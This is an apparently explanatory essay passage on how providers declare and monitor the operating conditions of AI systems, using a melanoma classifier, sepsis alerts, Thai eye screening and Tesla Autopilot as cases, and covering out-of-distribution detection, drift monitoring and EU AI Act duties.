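Engineers can deal with known hazards by redesigning the product or restricting its use. They also have to search for unknown hazards until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. They can't tell how much of that search is left, because they don't know how many hazards are still undiscovered.

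Teenage patients are hard to place in the grid because they are a known group, but nobody knows whether the classifier is safe for them. The instruction "Do not use with other cameras" is similarly ambiguous. The company may have tested a third camera and found that the software missed half the melanomas, or it may never have tested one. It should state which is true, because a clinic that owns only the third camera could reasonably run its own trial if the camera is untested, but not if the software has already failed on it.

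### Equal test scores, different models

Underspecification is one reason to doubt that a very good result inside the boundary makes good performance just outside it likely. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that perform equally well on held-out data. Those models may rely on different features of the input, and the provider can't tell from the test which ones a particular model uses.

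Suppose a simplified classifier uses two measurements of a lesion, the irregularity of its edge x₁ and its colour x₂, each on a scale from 0 to 1. It calculates the score wx₁ + (1 − w)x₂, where training determines the weight w, and flags lesions that score above 0.5. In all the company's photographs, x₁ and x₂ happen to be equal, so the score is the same for every w. The company therefore can't learn w from its test results, however many such photographs it uses.

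Then the clinic buys a camera that lowers the colour reading by 0.3. A melanoma that used to measure 0.6 on both features now has x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.3. With w = 1, its score is still 0.6, and the software flags it. With w = 0.5, its score falls to 0.45, and the software misses it. Two companies' products could therefore have identical test results with the old camera and perform very differently with the new one.

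D'Amour and colleagues found this effect in a model that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. They trained ten versions that differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training, then tested them on images from a type of camera that the training data didn't include. AUROC varied more between versions on these images than on the standard test, and more than the smaller sample of 287 images could easily explain (p = 0.007). Two of the versions gave almost equally reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types, but their reliability clearly differed for the fifth.

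A similar experiment with ten versions of a skin-condition classifier gave weaker results. Accuracy on one of the darker skin types, with 798 images, varied between versions somewhat more than expected by chance (p = 0.03). The next darker type had only 109 images, too few to show whether the versions differed. D'Amour and colleagues describe these results as exploratory.

The effect also appeared in a language model. The researchers trained 100 versions of it, using different random values, to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All of them answered between 96.0% and 96.5% of the standard test correctly, but the correlation between a version's guesses about professions and the actual share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. A provider of software that ranks job applications might therefore be unable to tell from the usual test score whether it is releasing a version that relies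 heavily on gender stereotypes or one that relies on them much less.

The melanoma company can use this as a simple check. It could train ten versions of its software and run them all on photographs from a new camera, even before anyone has established which lesions are melanomas. If the versions disagree much more than they did on cameras A and B, the training data don't determine how the software should treat the new images. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) deliberately searches for different models that fit the same data. The number of models it finds indicates how far the data are from determining a single solution.

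### When every version makes the same mistake

Disagreement between versions is stronger evidence of a problem than agreement is of reliability, because all the versions may have learned the same shortcut. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but does not do so reliably elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Winkler and colleagues in which a skin-lesion classifier relied strongly on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn on the skin around lesions they considered cancerous, so a model could do well partly by recognising the ink.

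Suppose 150 of the melanoma company's 200 test melanomas have ink marks, and the software flags 148 of these but only 32 of the 50 unmarked ones. Its overall sensitivity is then 90%, as declared. At the clinic, the dermatologist photographs the lesion before deciding whether to mark it. If the software performs there as it did on the unmarked lesions, its sensitivity is 64%.

Retraining with new random values wouldn't remove this shortcut, because using the ink improves results on the company's data. Adding another 10,000 photographs from hospitals that mark lesions in the same way wouldn't remove it either. The company needs photographs in which ink and cancer don't go together, such as harmless lesions with ink and melanomas without it, but it won't know to collect them unless somebody suspects that the system is using the ink.

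### Can test results predict performance elsewhere?

Theory provides a limit on how much accuracy can change between two sets of conditions:

|accuracy in the old conditions − accuracy in the new conditions| ≤ d,

where d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. If d is 0.05, an accuracy of 90% can't fall below 85%. But if a computer can tell from every photograph which camera took it, d is 1 and the formula permits any accuracy from zero to 100%. A new camera could easily leave such a signature.

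Experiments have given more encouraging results. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on familiar and new data. The new data included freshly collected photographs, satellite images from later years and wildlife pictures from cameras in other places. Accuracy usually fell, but by a predictable amount. After rescaling, the results lay close to a straight line,

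Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a + b × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function that also appears in randomised smoothing. For 219 models tested on new photographs of the ImageNet type, the line explained 99.6% of the variation. With a = −0.5 and b = 1, for example, a model with 90% accuracy on familiar data would have 78% on the new data, and one with 95% would have 87%.

That is useful for choosing between models, since it suggests that improving ordinary accuracy also improves accuracy in other conditions. It is much less useful for setting a boundary, because the company needs correctly labelled cases from the new conditions to find a and b, and once it has those it can test its classifier on them directly. It can't find a and b for a camera that doesn't exist yet.

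Under some shifts, accuracy on familiar data doesn't reliably predict accuracy on new data. Miller and colleagues tested models that detect breast cancer in tissue images, using images from a hospital that was not in the training data and had different staining and imaging procedures. Among models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The variation persisted when the researchers averaged each model's accuracy over ten training runs. Altering the training images more aggressively reduced the variation but didn't eliminate it.

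D'Amour and colleagues also found little correlation between accuracy on ordinary photographs and accuracy on damaged images when they compared models of nearly equal quality. They trained the same image network 50 times. Across the 50 versions, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 2.4 on heavily pixelated ones. This is compatible with Miller and colleagues' finding, because they compared models ranging from poor to excellent. A provider's final choice is usually between several good models, where the line is least useful.

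Later work has questioned what the line means. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), Teney and colleagues reported that better results on familiar data can go with worse results on new data, and that earlier studies could have missed this because of how they selected models. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025), Salaudeen and colleagues argued that a neat line may be a sign that the test is not demanding enough. If the ink marks are still there in the new photographs, a model that relies on them will keep doing well, and the benchmark won't show how it performs without them. This seems the most important objection for safety, because the shifts that break a shortcut are the ones a provider most needs to know about.

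### Sepsis alerts in American hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors must treat quickly. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals used it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

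In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At the alert level they studied, the model missed 1,709 of these cases (67%) and raised alerts in 6,971 stays, only about 12% of which involved sepsis.

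Part of the gap arose because Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition with little clinical meaning. The original model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect an infection, so this input resembles the ink marks.

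The Michigan result therefore does not cleanly measure distribution shift, although people often cite it as if it did. Evidence from other hospitals shows more clearly that performance varies. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies with 922,754 cases and found an average AUROC of 0.65. Chance explained almost none of the differences between hospitals.

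Epic declared a level of performance for its sepsis model, but to be useful, the declaration also needed to include how Epic decided who had sepsis and when it began. A hospital could then have seen that the model might mostly alert doctors to patients they were already treating. Even from a complete declaration, the hospital couldn't have known what AUROC to expect on its own wards.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 patient visits in four health systems that had all made that adjustment. The new version outperformed the old one in all four, with AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92. Epic's own tests at three sites had given 0.83 to 0.86. One health system's result fell slightly below that range, and two were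 above it.

A single alert level wouldn't have worked for all four. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to raise an alert at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have caught fewer cases. Even at these settings, only 13% to 26% of patients with alerts had sepsis. The study also has a feedback problem that including more patients wouldn't solve. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics. The researchers used those orders to identify sepsis, which could make the model look more accurate than it is.

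The second version has one precise limit. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no complete blood count is available. At Emory, 9.8% of sepsis patients met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and without a blood count, compared with 30.1% at Michigan. The declared limit is useful because a hospital can count such patients before it installs the software. But it leaves almost a third of Michigan's sepsis patients without a reliable warning, so the hospital has to find another way to protect them.

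### Eye screening in Thailand

When Google tested its retinopathy software in Thailand, the country had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses normally sent photographs of patients' eyes to a specialist, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, in MIT Technology Review, reports that the software identified retinopathy with more than 90% accuracy and could in principle give a result within ten minutes.

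Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics. The software rejected images below a certain quality, as the melanoma classifier does. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the software rejected more than a fifth of the images. Those patients were referred to a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse could see nothing wrong. Uploading an image took 60 to 90 seconds, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*, and one nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in the first two hours.

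Here the software enforced a boundary on image quality, which probably prevented some wrong diagnoses. But a health ministry can't tell from an image-quality threshold whether a particular room is dark enough for retinal photographs, or how many patients will have to travel. If the boundary had been declared in terms of the room, the camera and the internet connection, the clinics could have measured these beforehand. Google could have foreseen poor lighting and slow connections, but accuracy tests on good photographs gave it no reason to look for them.

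As part of the remedy, the researchers had eye specialists review rejected images together with the patient's records before deciding on a referral (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). In a trial that ran alongside the fieldwork, Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*) analysed 7,651 patients at nine sites. For the severe forms of the disease, the software had a sensitivity of 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked its work, and almost the same specificity. A report of only the nurses' difficulties or only the software's accuracy would have misled a clinic.

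### Tesla Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. In a report to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Tesla said that the steering function is "designed and intended for use on controlled-access highways", unless it is operating with a separate feature for city streets. Controlled-access highways have no cross traffic.

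NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021, after 11 incidents involving parked emergency vehicles. Its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use. Investigators set aside 377 because the evidence was unclear, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot had little to do with the crash. In 211 others, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path, and 13 of those crashes were fatal. For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long the hazard had been visible. In 59 of those 109, an attentive driver would have had at least five seconds to react.

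In one fatal crash, in July 2023 in Warrenton, Virginia, the car hit the side of a lorry turning across its path on a rural highway with cross traffic. This condition had been foreseen and excluded, because "controlled-access" rules out roads with cross traffic. But NHTSA didn't sort its crashes by road type, so its figures don't show how many were outside the intended roads. Its main finding was about inattentive drivers, who are dangerous on motorways too.

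The declared limit on road type did little good because drivers could still use Autopilot on other roads. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's weak system for keeping drivers attentive didn't suit its "permissive operating capabilities", and that this mismatch led to foreseeable misuse. It also criticised the name, which may lead drivers to trust the system too much. Clearer wording in the manual would probably have changed little. The manufacturer could have enforced the limit because a car can look up the type of road on a map, which isn't possible for bad lighting in a clinic.

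In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles for a software update with stronger controls. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and immediately opened another into whether the update was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites crashes of updated cars and notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. The inquiry also covers use "in environments the system is not designed for". By 28 January 2026, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 vehicles, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure doesn't show whether the update keeps drivers attentive or off roads the system was not designed for.

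### What more testing can add

Providers could have foreseen and listed the conditions involved in all three cases (cross traffic, poor lighting and disputed diagnoses). This suggests that better lists could prevent many failures, but the sample is biased because investigators can only explain failures whose causes they eventually recognise.

Collecting more varied data helps, but only with the conditions that somebody chose to vary. Photographs from a third camera would add that camera to the tested conditions, and they might also stop the model from relying on a shortcut that worked for cameras A and B. Google advises in *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* that the quality and diversity of training data matter more than volume. Pretraining on a large general collection of images is no substitute for this variety. For wildlife pictures, it changed the relation between accuracy on familiar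 and new data, but it didn't make results at the unfamiliar cancer hospital more predictable.

Simulation can supply conditions that are too rare or dangerous to wait for, such as a lorry turning across a highway at dusk. It can also combine known conditions in ways that no engineer planned, which occasionally reveals something unexpected. But it can't produce a kind of object or behaviour that the simulator doesn't represent. For example, if the simulator's programmers never thought of skin cream, none of its simulated photographs will show any.

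A provider can also test beyond its own limits, for example by increasing blur well past the declared maximum. If sensitivity falls only gradually past that point, the clinic has some margin for error. D'Amour and colleagues describe other stress tests for hidden weaknesses, such as comparing results across groups of patients or checking whether the answer changes when one detail of an image does. For example, a provider could digitally add ink to images of harmless lesions. These tests are worth the modest effort, although in the experiment with 50 versions of an image network, success with one kind of image damage was only weakly related to success with the others.

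Of these methods, only a limited pilot can expose a system to a condition nobody listed. Slow connections and impatient patients were already present in the Thai clinics, so nobody had to put them in a test plan. Specialists checked every image in the accompanying trial, which limited the danger to patients. But pilots are small, so they can miss rare conditions. If a dangerous condition affects one patient in 10,000, there is about a 47% chance that it won't occur in a trial of 7,651 patients. Staff also have to notice the failures. Tesla mostly receives data only on crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that US police record. A missed melanoma may take months to be discovered, so the melanoma company would have to follow its pilot patients for at least that long.

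A careful pilot can even provide a rough estimate of u, the missing share, which otherwise has to be guessed. Suppose staff record the unusual circumstances of each of 1,000 lesions, and 15 circumstances occur exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical formula, divides the number of circumstances seen once by the number of cases, which suggests that about 1.5% of future lesions will involve a circumstance that did not appear in the pilot. The estimate holds only for clinics like those in the pilot and only while their patients and equipment stay the same, so it doesn't cover a medicine that reaches the market the following year.

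## How can a system be caught leaving its declared conditions?

A provider that can't test every condition can try to build a system that detects when it has left the tested ones and stops relying on the model. A runtime monitor is software that makes this check during use. The melanoma classifier already has two simple monitors, the focus check and the check on the camera model. They work because the company has defined both limits exactly. It is much harder to detect a photograph that is unusual in a way nobody has defined.

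### Stopping, handing over or doing less

A monitor is only useful if the system can do something safe after an alarm. The classifier can refuse to label the photograph, which does little harm because the dermatologist examines the lesion anyway. A shuttle bus can pull over or continue at walking pace. A car on a motorway has fewer options, since stopping in its lane is dangerous and a passenger who hasn't been watching the road needs time to take over.

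*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* includes two safeguards among its checks for technical robustness: a human fallback, which transfers control to a person when the system fails, and a fail-over architecture, in which redundant components keep the system running. Redundancy helps if a computer breaks down, but a second copy of the same model would make the same mistake on an unfamiliar photograph. For unfamiliar inputs, the fallback has to work differently from the model, as a dermatologist or a simple emergency brake does.

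### Checks on measurable limits

When a declared limit is a number or a name, the software can check a recorded value against it. It can read the camera model from the image file, the patient's age from the clinic's records and the rainfall from a gauge on the shuttle's roof. These checks need few resources, and the software can show the user exactly which limit has been broken.

Checks on declared conditions mostly fail for ordinary reasons. Archive software may delete the camera's name from the file, or a nurse may enter 18 as the age of a 16-year-old so that the classifier will accept the photograph. A measurement can also arrive late. Suppose a shuttle's limit is 5 mm of rain per hour, averaged over five minutes. If a dry spell ends in a sudden downpour of 20 mm per hour, the average takes 75 seconds to reach the limit, and by then a shuttle travelling at 30 km/h has covered 625 metres.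 Its maker should also use a faster warning signal, such as the rainfall over the last ten seconds.

Direct checks can't detect a condition that nobody listed, or one that leaves no trace in the recorded data. For example, a patient's image file doesn't show that they used a new skin cream that morning.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector gives each input x a familiarity score s(x) and flags the input if the score is below a threshold. Engineers often set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, so the other 5% trigger false alarms. They usually compare detectors by AUROC, which here measures how well the scores separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs.

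The simplest detectors use the classifier's own confidence,

s(x) = the largest of the probabilities p(k | x),

where p(k | x) is the probability the classifier assigns to answer k. The hope is that it will hesitate over anything strange. But its probabilities must add up to 100% across the answers it knows, which leaves nothing for "something else". Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that a classifier trained on cats and dogs may confidently give an aeroplane one of those labels if the aeroplane has a feature that separates the two animals. The opposite error also occurs. A mole on the borderline between harmless and cancerous gets a low confidence score even if the training data contained hundreds like it.

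Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, trained a classifier to identify the instruments in videos of gallbladder operations. When it labelled an image "grasper", its average confidence was 79% on familiar images and 94% on images of robotic instruments from kidney operations on pigs, which were not in its training data.

A second family of detectors uses distance. Before a neural network gives its answer, it converts the image into a list of numbers, called features. If φ(x) is that list, μ_c the average list for training images of class c, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

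d(x) = min over c of (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c).

With a single feature, this is the squared number of standard deviations from the nearest class average. If melanomas are the nearest class and average 10 on that feature with a standard deviation of 2, a photograph with a value of 16 is three standard deviations from that average, so its squared distance is 9.

Distance detectors fail when a network's features don't capture what is unusual about an input. A network keeps the information that helps with its task and may discard the rest. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used the distance to detect dogs. The AUROC was 0.54, barely better than guessing, because training had not required the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat.

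The two families performed differently on skin photographs. In *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024) trained networks on images without rulers and treated 250 images with rulers as unfamiliar. For one type of network, the confidence score detected the images with rulers with an AUROC of 0.49, compared with 0.77 for the Mahalanobis distance. Confidence was slightly better at separating correct from incorrect diagnoses, with 0.64 against 0.62. An unfamiliar photograph isn't necessarily misdiagnosed, so Anthony and Kamnitsas recommend applying both checks, although the software then rejects more images.

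The third approach models the probability density p(x) of familiar inputs and flags inputs with a low density. Li and colleagues show that a more accurate density model can be a worse detector. Suppose the brightness of familiar photographs follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while photographs from a new camera have mean 2 and the same spread. A perfect model of the familiar photographs assigns the same density to −2 and +2, although the new camera almost never produces −2. Its AUROC is about 0.86. A badly wrong model, with its mean far below zero, assigns lower densities to brighter photographs and reaches 0.92. The company can't exploit this without knowing in advance that the new camera's photographs will be brighter rather than darker.

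Common remedies have drawbacks. Developers can train a classifier to be uncertain about a collection of strange images, but in Li and colleagues' experiment this cut accuracy by more than 10% on images that showed familiar objects in an altered form. Comparing several trained versions of a model, as the melanoma company might do for a new camera, becomes less informative as the training set grows, because more photographs from cameras A and B make the versions' predictions more similar without making the third camera any more familiar.

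Li and colleagues also argue that developers often need a model to cope with a change, such as images from another hospital, more than they need it to flag the change. That is true of most changes a provider can foresee. But until the company has evidence that its classifier copes with the third camera, a warning better reflects what the company knows.

### How well do detectors work?

*Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compares 23 detectors on everyday photographs, medical images and industrial inspection images. The table gives the average AUROC of five of them.

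| Detector | Everyday | Medical | Industrial | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM (distance, using features from several stages of the network) | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| MDS++ (distance, using features from a late stage) | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| MDSEns (distances at several stages, weighted using unfamiliar examples) | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| GRAM (correlations between features) | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
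| Plain confidence | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

PRISM is Krumpl and colleagues' own method. It multiplies an image's distance from the nearest class, measured within the main patterns of the training data, by the part of the image's features that those patterns can't explain. It had the best overall average, but other methods beat it on medical and industrial images. MDSEns, the best on medical images, had an AUROC of only 0.54 on the largest set of everyday photographs. A provider therefore can't choose a detector from a general ranking.

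A detector with an AUROC of 0.94 can still miss many unfamiliar inputs. With the threshold set to pass 95% of familiar images, PRISM let through an average of 24% of the unfamiliar ones on the larger test sets. Unfamiliar inputs that closely resemble the training data are the hardest to detect. With the same kind of threshold, the detector in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) let through 18% of texture images but 61% of images from a collection chosen to resemble the familiar ones.

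A new camera is a similarly subtle change. In one of Gutbrod and colleagues' tests, the unfamiliar tissue images differed from the familiar ones mainly in the scanner used. MDSEns had an AUROC of 0.99, while the other 23 detectors scored between 0.48 and 0.60. MDSEns had an advantage because its developers set its weights using examples of unfamiliar images. If the file records the camera model, checking that record is simpler and more reliable than any of these methods.

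### Is reliable detection possible in principle?

Fang, Li and colleagues proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) that no method can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs in general. "Learnable" means that, with enough familiar examples, the detector's error gets as close as desired to the lowest possible error for every permitted kind of unfamiliar data.

If the third camera sometimes produces exactly the same image as camera A, no rule can always tell which camera took it. Even if the cameras never produce the same image, the training data may not show which photographs the detector should flag. Suppose the company has no photographs with a brightness between 60 and 62. Cameras A and B may produce such photographs that the sample happened to miss, or only the third camera may produce them. The detector should accept these photographs in the first case and flag them in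 the second, but the same training data fit both cases.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that extra assumptions can make detection learnable. One such assumption is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs are always more than a known distance t apart. The detector then accepts anything within t of a training example. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and with enough examples it accepts nearly every familiar one. Detection is also learnable if the two kinds of input don't overlap and the density of either changes smoothly, within a known limit. If the familiar inputs all lie within a known range, it is possible to say in advance how many examples are enough.

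A provider can rarely confirm such assumptions, because it would need to know how far the next unlisted condition will be from its training data. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) are more optimistic about images that clearly differ from the familiar ones in both content and style, but they conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. Detectors can still be useful, but these theorems mean that a claim such as "the software detects unsuitable images" needs the same detail as any other robustness claim, including which unsuitable images the provider tried and what share the software caught.

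### Most alarms are false

Like the classifier's own alarms in a screening programme, a monitor's alarms are mostly false if real cases are rare. Suppose 1% of a clinic's photographs are outside the boundary, and a monitor flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. Among 10,000 photographs:

| | Outside the boundary | Inside | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |

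Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15%, are real. This monitor misses 10% of unfamiliar images, compared with PRISM's average of 24%. For at least half the alarms to be real, it would have to flag no more than about 0.9% of familiar images while still catching 90% of unfamiliar ones.

A clinic that takes 10,000 photographs a year would get two or three alarms per working day, but fewer than two real ones a week. Because more than five in six alarms would be false, some staff will start dismissing them unread. If the software lets staff override an alarm with one click, the alarms may protect very few patients after the first month.

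The company can reduce this problem by tying each alarm to an action that is worth taking even if the alarm is false. Retaking a photograph takes little time, and the nurse can see what to change from a message such as "image darker than usual", but not from "unfamiliar input". If a second photograph also fails, the software can withhold its label, and the dermatologist decides without it. In the Thai eye clinics, a rejected image could mean a trip to another clinic on another day, so the same rate of false alarms would have done much more harm.

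Rejections also affect the declared performance. Suppose the classifier rejects 20 of the 200 melanomas in a test, 10 of which it would have missed. Its sensitivity rises from 90% to 94% on the remaining 180, although it now finds 170 melanomas instead of 180. The company should declare what share of all images and what share of melanomas the classifier rejects.

### Monitoring for drift

Some changes are too small to detect in a single photograph but become obvious over hundreds. Suppose a firmware update makes photographs redder by 0.3 standard deviations. A monitor that flags the reddest 5% of ordinary photographs would flag only 9% of the new ones. But the average redness of 400 photographs has a standard error of 0.05 standard deviations, so the shift is six times the standard error and almost certainly real. Drift monitoring means tracking such averages over time. The provider has to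 decide how large a shift matters, because with enough photographs even a small seasonal change, such as people getting suntans, will trigger an alarm.

A change in the data doesn't reveal whether the classifier has become worse. The company expects it to flag 26% of lesions: 90% of the melanomas, which make up 20% of lesions, and 10% of the rest. Suppose the share falls to 20%. There are at least two possible explanations:

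| | Harmful change | Harmless change |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Sensitivity fell to 60% | Melanomas fell to 12.5% of lesions |
| Lesions flagged | 20% | 20% |
| Flagged lesions that are melanomas | 60% | 56% |
| Unflagged lesions that are melanomas | 10% | 1.6% |

In the first case the software has become dangerous, while in the second family doctors have merely begun to refer more patients. If doctors remove only the flagged lesions, the clinic gets laboratory results only for those, and these results hardly help it tell the two cases apart. It has to follow up a random sample of the unflagged lesions. Among 100 of them, it would expect about ten melanomas in the first case and one or two in the second.

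Checking the software's outputs against the correct answers takes time. If those answers come from a follow-up examination after three months, a clinic that sees 10,000 lesions a year will have used the software on another 2,500 by then. At a sensitivity of 60%, the software would miss 200 of the 500 melanomas among them, compared with 50 at the declared sensitivity. The dermatologist would catch some of these, but nobody would know how many. For software that ranks job applications, the correct answer may never be known, because an employer doesn't find out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

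Owotogbe and colleagues note that robustness evidence can go out of date when the data, the deployed model or the conditions of use change. A provider can monitor the data and the model fairly well remotely, but usually depends on its customers to report changes in the conditions of use.

### Logs, monitoring and incident reports

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, partly to help identify risks and support monitoring after sale. For the classifier, a useful log entry would include the software version, camera model, focus score, familiarity score, label and the reason for any rejection. Logs must be kept for at least six months, which may be too short because a missed melanoma can be discovered later. The company and the clinic could agree on a longer period, within the limits of data-protection law.

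Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a plan that forms part of the technical documentation. In Osborne Clarke's version of the amended Act, the purpose of this monitoring is to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. The clinic has the laboratory results, so the company, as provider, should settle in the sales contract which results the clinic will share and how often.

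Under Article 73, providers must report serious incidents to market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that supervise products on sale (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*). A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm Jones Walker puts the deadlines at two to 15 days, depending on the incident's type and severity. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the duty as an early warning system that should let authorities spot harmful patterns.

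Incident reporting under Article 73 of the EU AI Act is a poor early warning of drift. A melanoma classifier with a declared sensitivity of 90% is expected to miss some melanomas, so a single miss doesn't show whether sensitivity is still 90% or has fallen to 60%. For AI systems that are medical devices, Article 73 also covers only breaches of fundamental rights, and manufacturers report deaths and injuries under device law instead. Device law also requires them to report statistically significant increases in certain less serious incidents and expected side effects, which is better suited to detecting drift.

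Sources disagree about when these duties begin. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws, lists Articles 72 and 73 as applicable since 2 August 2026 to AI in Section A products such as medical devices. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary of the 2026 amendment, says the high-risk obligations for Annex I products were delayed by 12 months and makes no exception for these two articles. The melanoma company has little to gain from waiting, because device law already requires it to monitor its product after sale.

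### Moving the boundary after release

If monitoring shows that many clinics have bought the third camera, the company may want to add it to the declaration. Under the AI Act, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, but changes planned in the initial assessment do not count as substantial. Article 43(4) applies this exception to systems that continue to learn after sale, if the provider determined the changes in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

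The classifier doesn't learn between releases, so Article 43(4) doesn't apply to it directly. The general definition should still let the company plan the addition of a camera. Read literally, it might also let a provider plan a change of intended purpose, such as extending it to teenagers, without a new assessment. That reading would go too far if the plan only stated an ambition. An assessor can approve a change in advance only if the plan specifies the evidence the company must have before making it.

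The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed procedure. Since December 2022, US law has expressly allowed the agency to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. The plan describes the intended changes, the protocol for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. The manufacturer can make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

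A plan for the third camera might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Change | Add one new camera model to the approved list, without retraining the classifier. |
| Test | Photograph the same 400 melanomas and 1,600 harmless lesions with camera B and the new model. |
| Criterion | The 95% upper bound on the loss is at most 3 percentage points for both sensitivity and specificity. |
| If the test fails | The software continues to reject images from the new camera. |
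| Main risk | The new camera may perform worse on dark skin, so the company reports those results separately. |
| After release | Compare rejection rates and laboratory results for the new camera every month for a year. |

Such a plan commits the company to a pass mark before it sees the results, and spares it a full reassessment for every new camera. The plan has to be narrow, because one that said "improve performance and extend compatibility as needed" would allow almost any change and leave an assessor with nothing to check. No plan can cover a condition the company hasn't foreseen, such as the medicine that makes melanomas paler.

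If that medicine appeared and monitoring showed that the software was missing melanomas in patients who took it, the company would need to narrow the boundary at once, because the AI Act requires providers to take immediate corrective action when a system no longer meets the requirements. The company would do better to release an update than to send every clinic a revised page of instructions, which some doctors wouldn't read. The update could add a question about the medicine before each scan and withhold the label if the patient takes it.

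## Can a boundary be declared for a system built on a general-purpose model?

The melanoma classifier accepts one kind of photograph and returns one of two labels, so its maker can describe almost everything the software is for. A large language model, the type of model behind chatbots, accepts nearly any text and can be applied to nearly any task. An office might use the same model to write a birthday card and to rank 200 applicants for a warehouse job, but only the ranking is a high-risk use under the AI Act.

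The Act's requirements depend on an intended purpose, so they are hard to apply to a general-purpose model. Nobody can choose an accuracy metric for "any task" or collect test data that represent every request a person might type. But a company can state a purpose for a particular product that contains the model, and the Act sets separate duties for the model and for the high-risk system built on it.

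### Duties of the model supplier and the system provider

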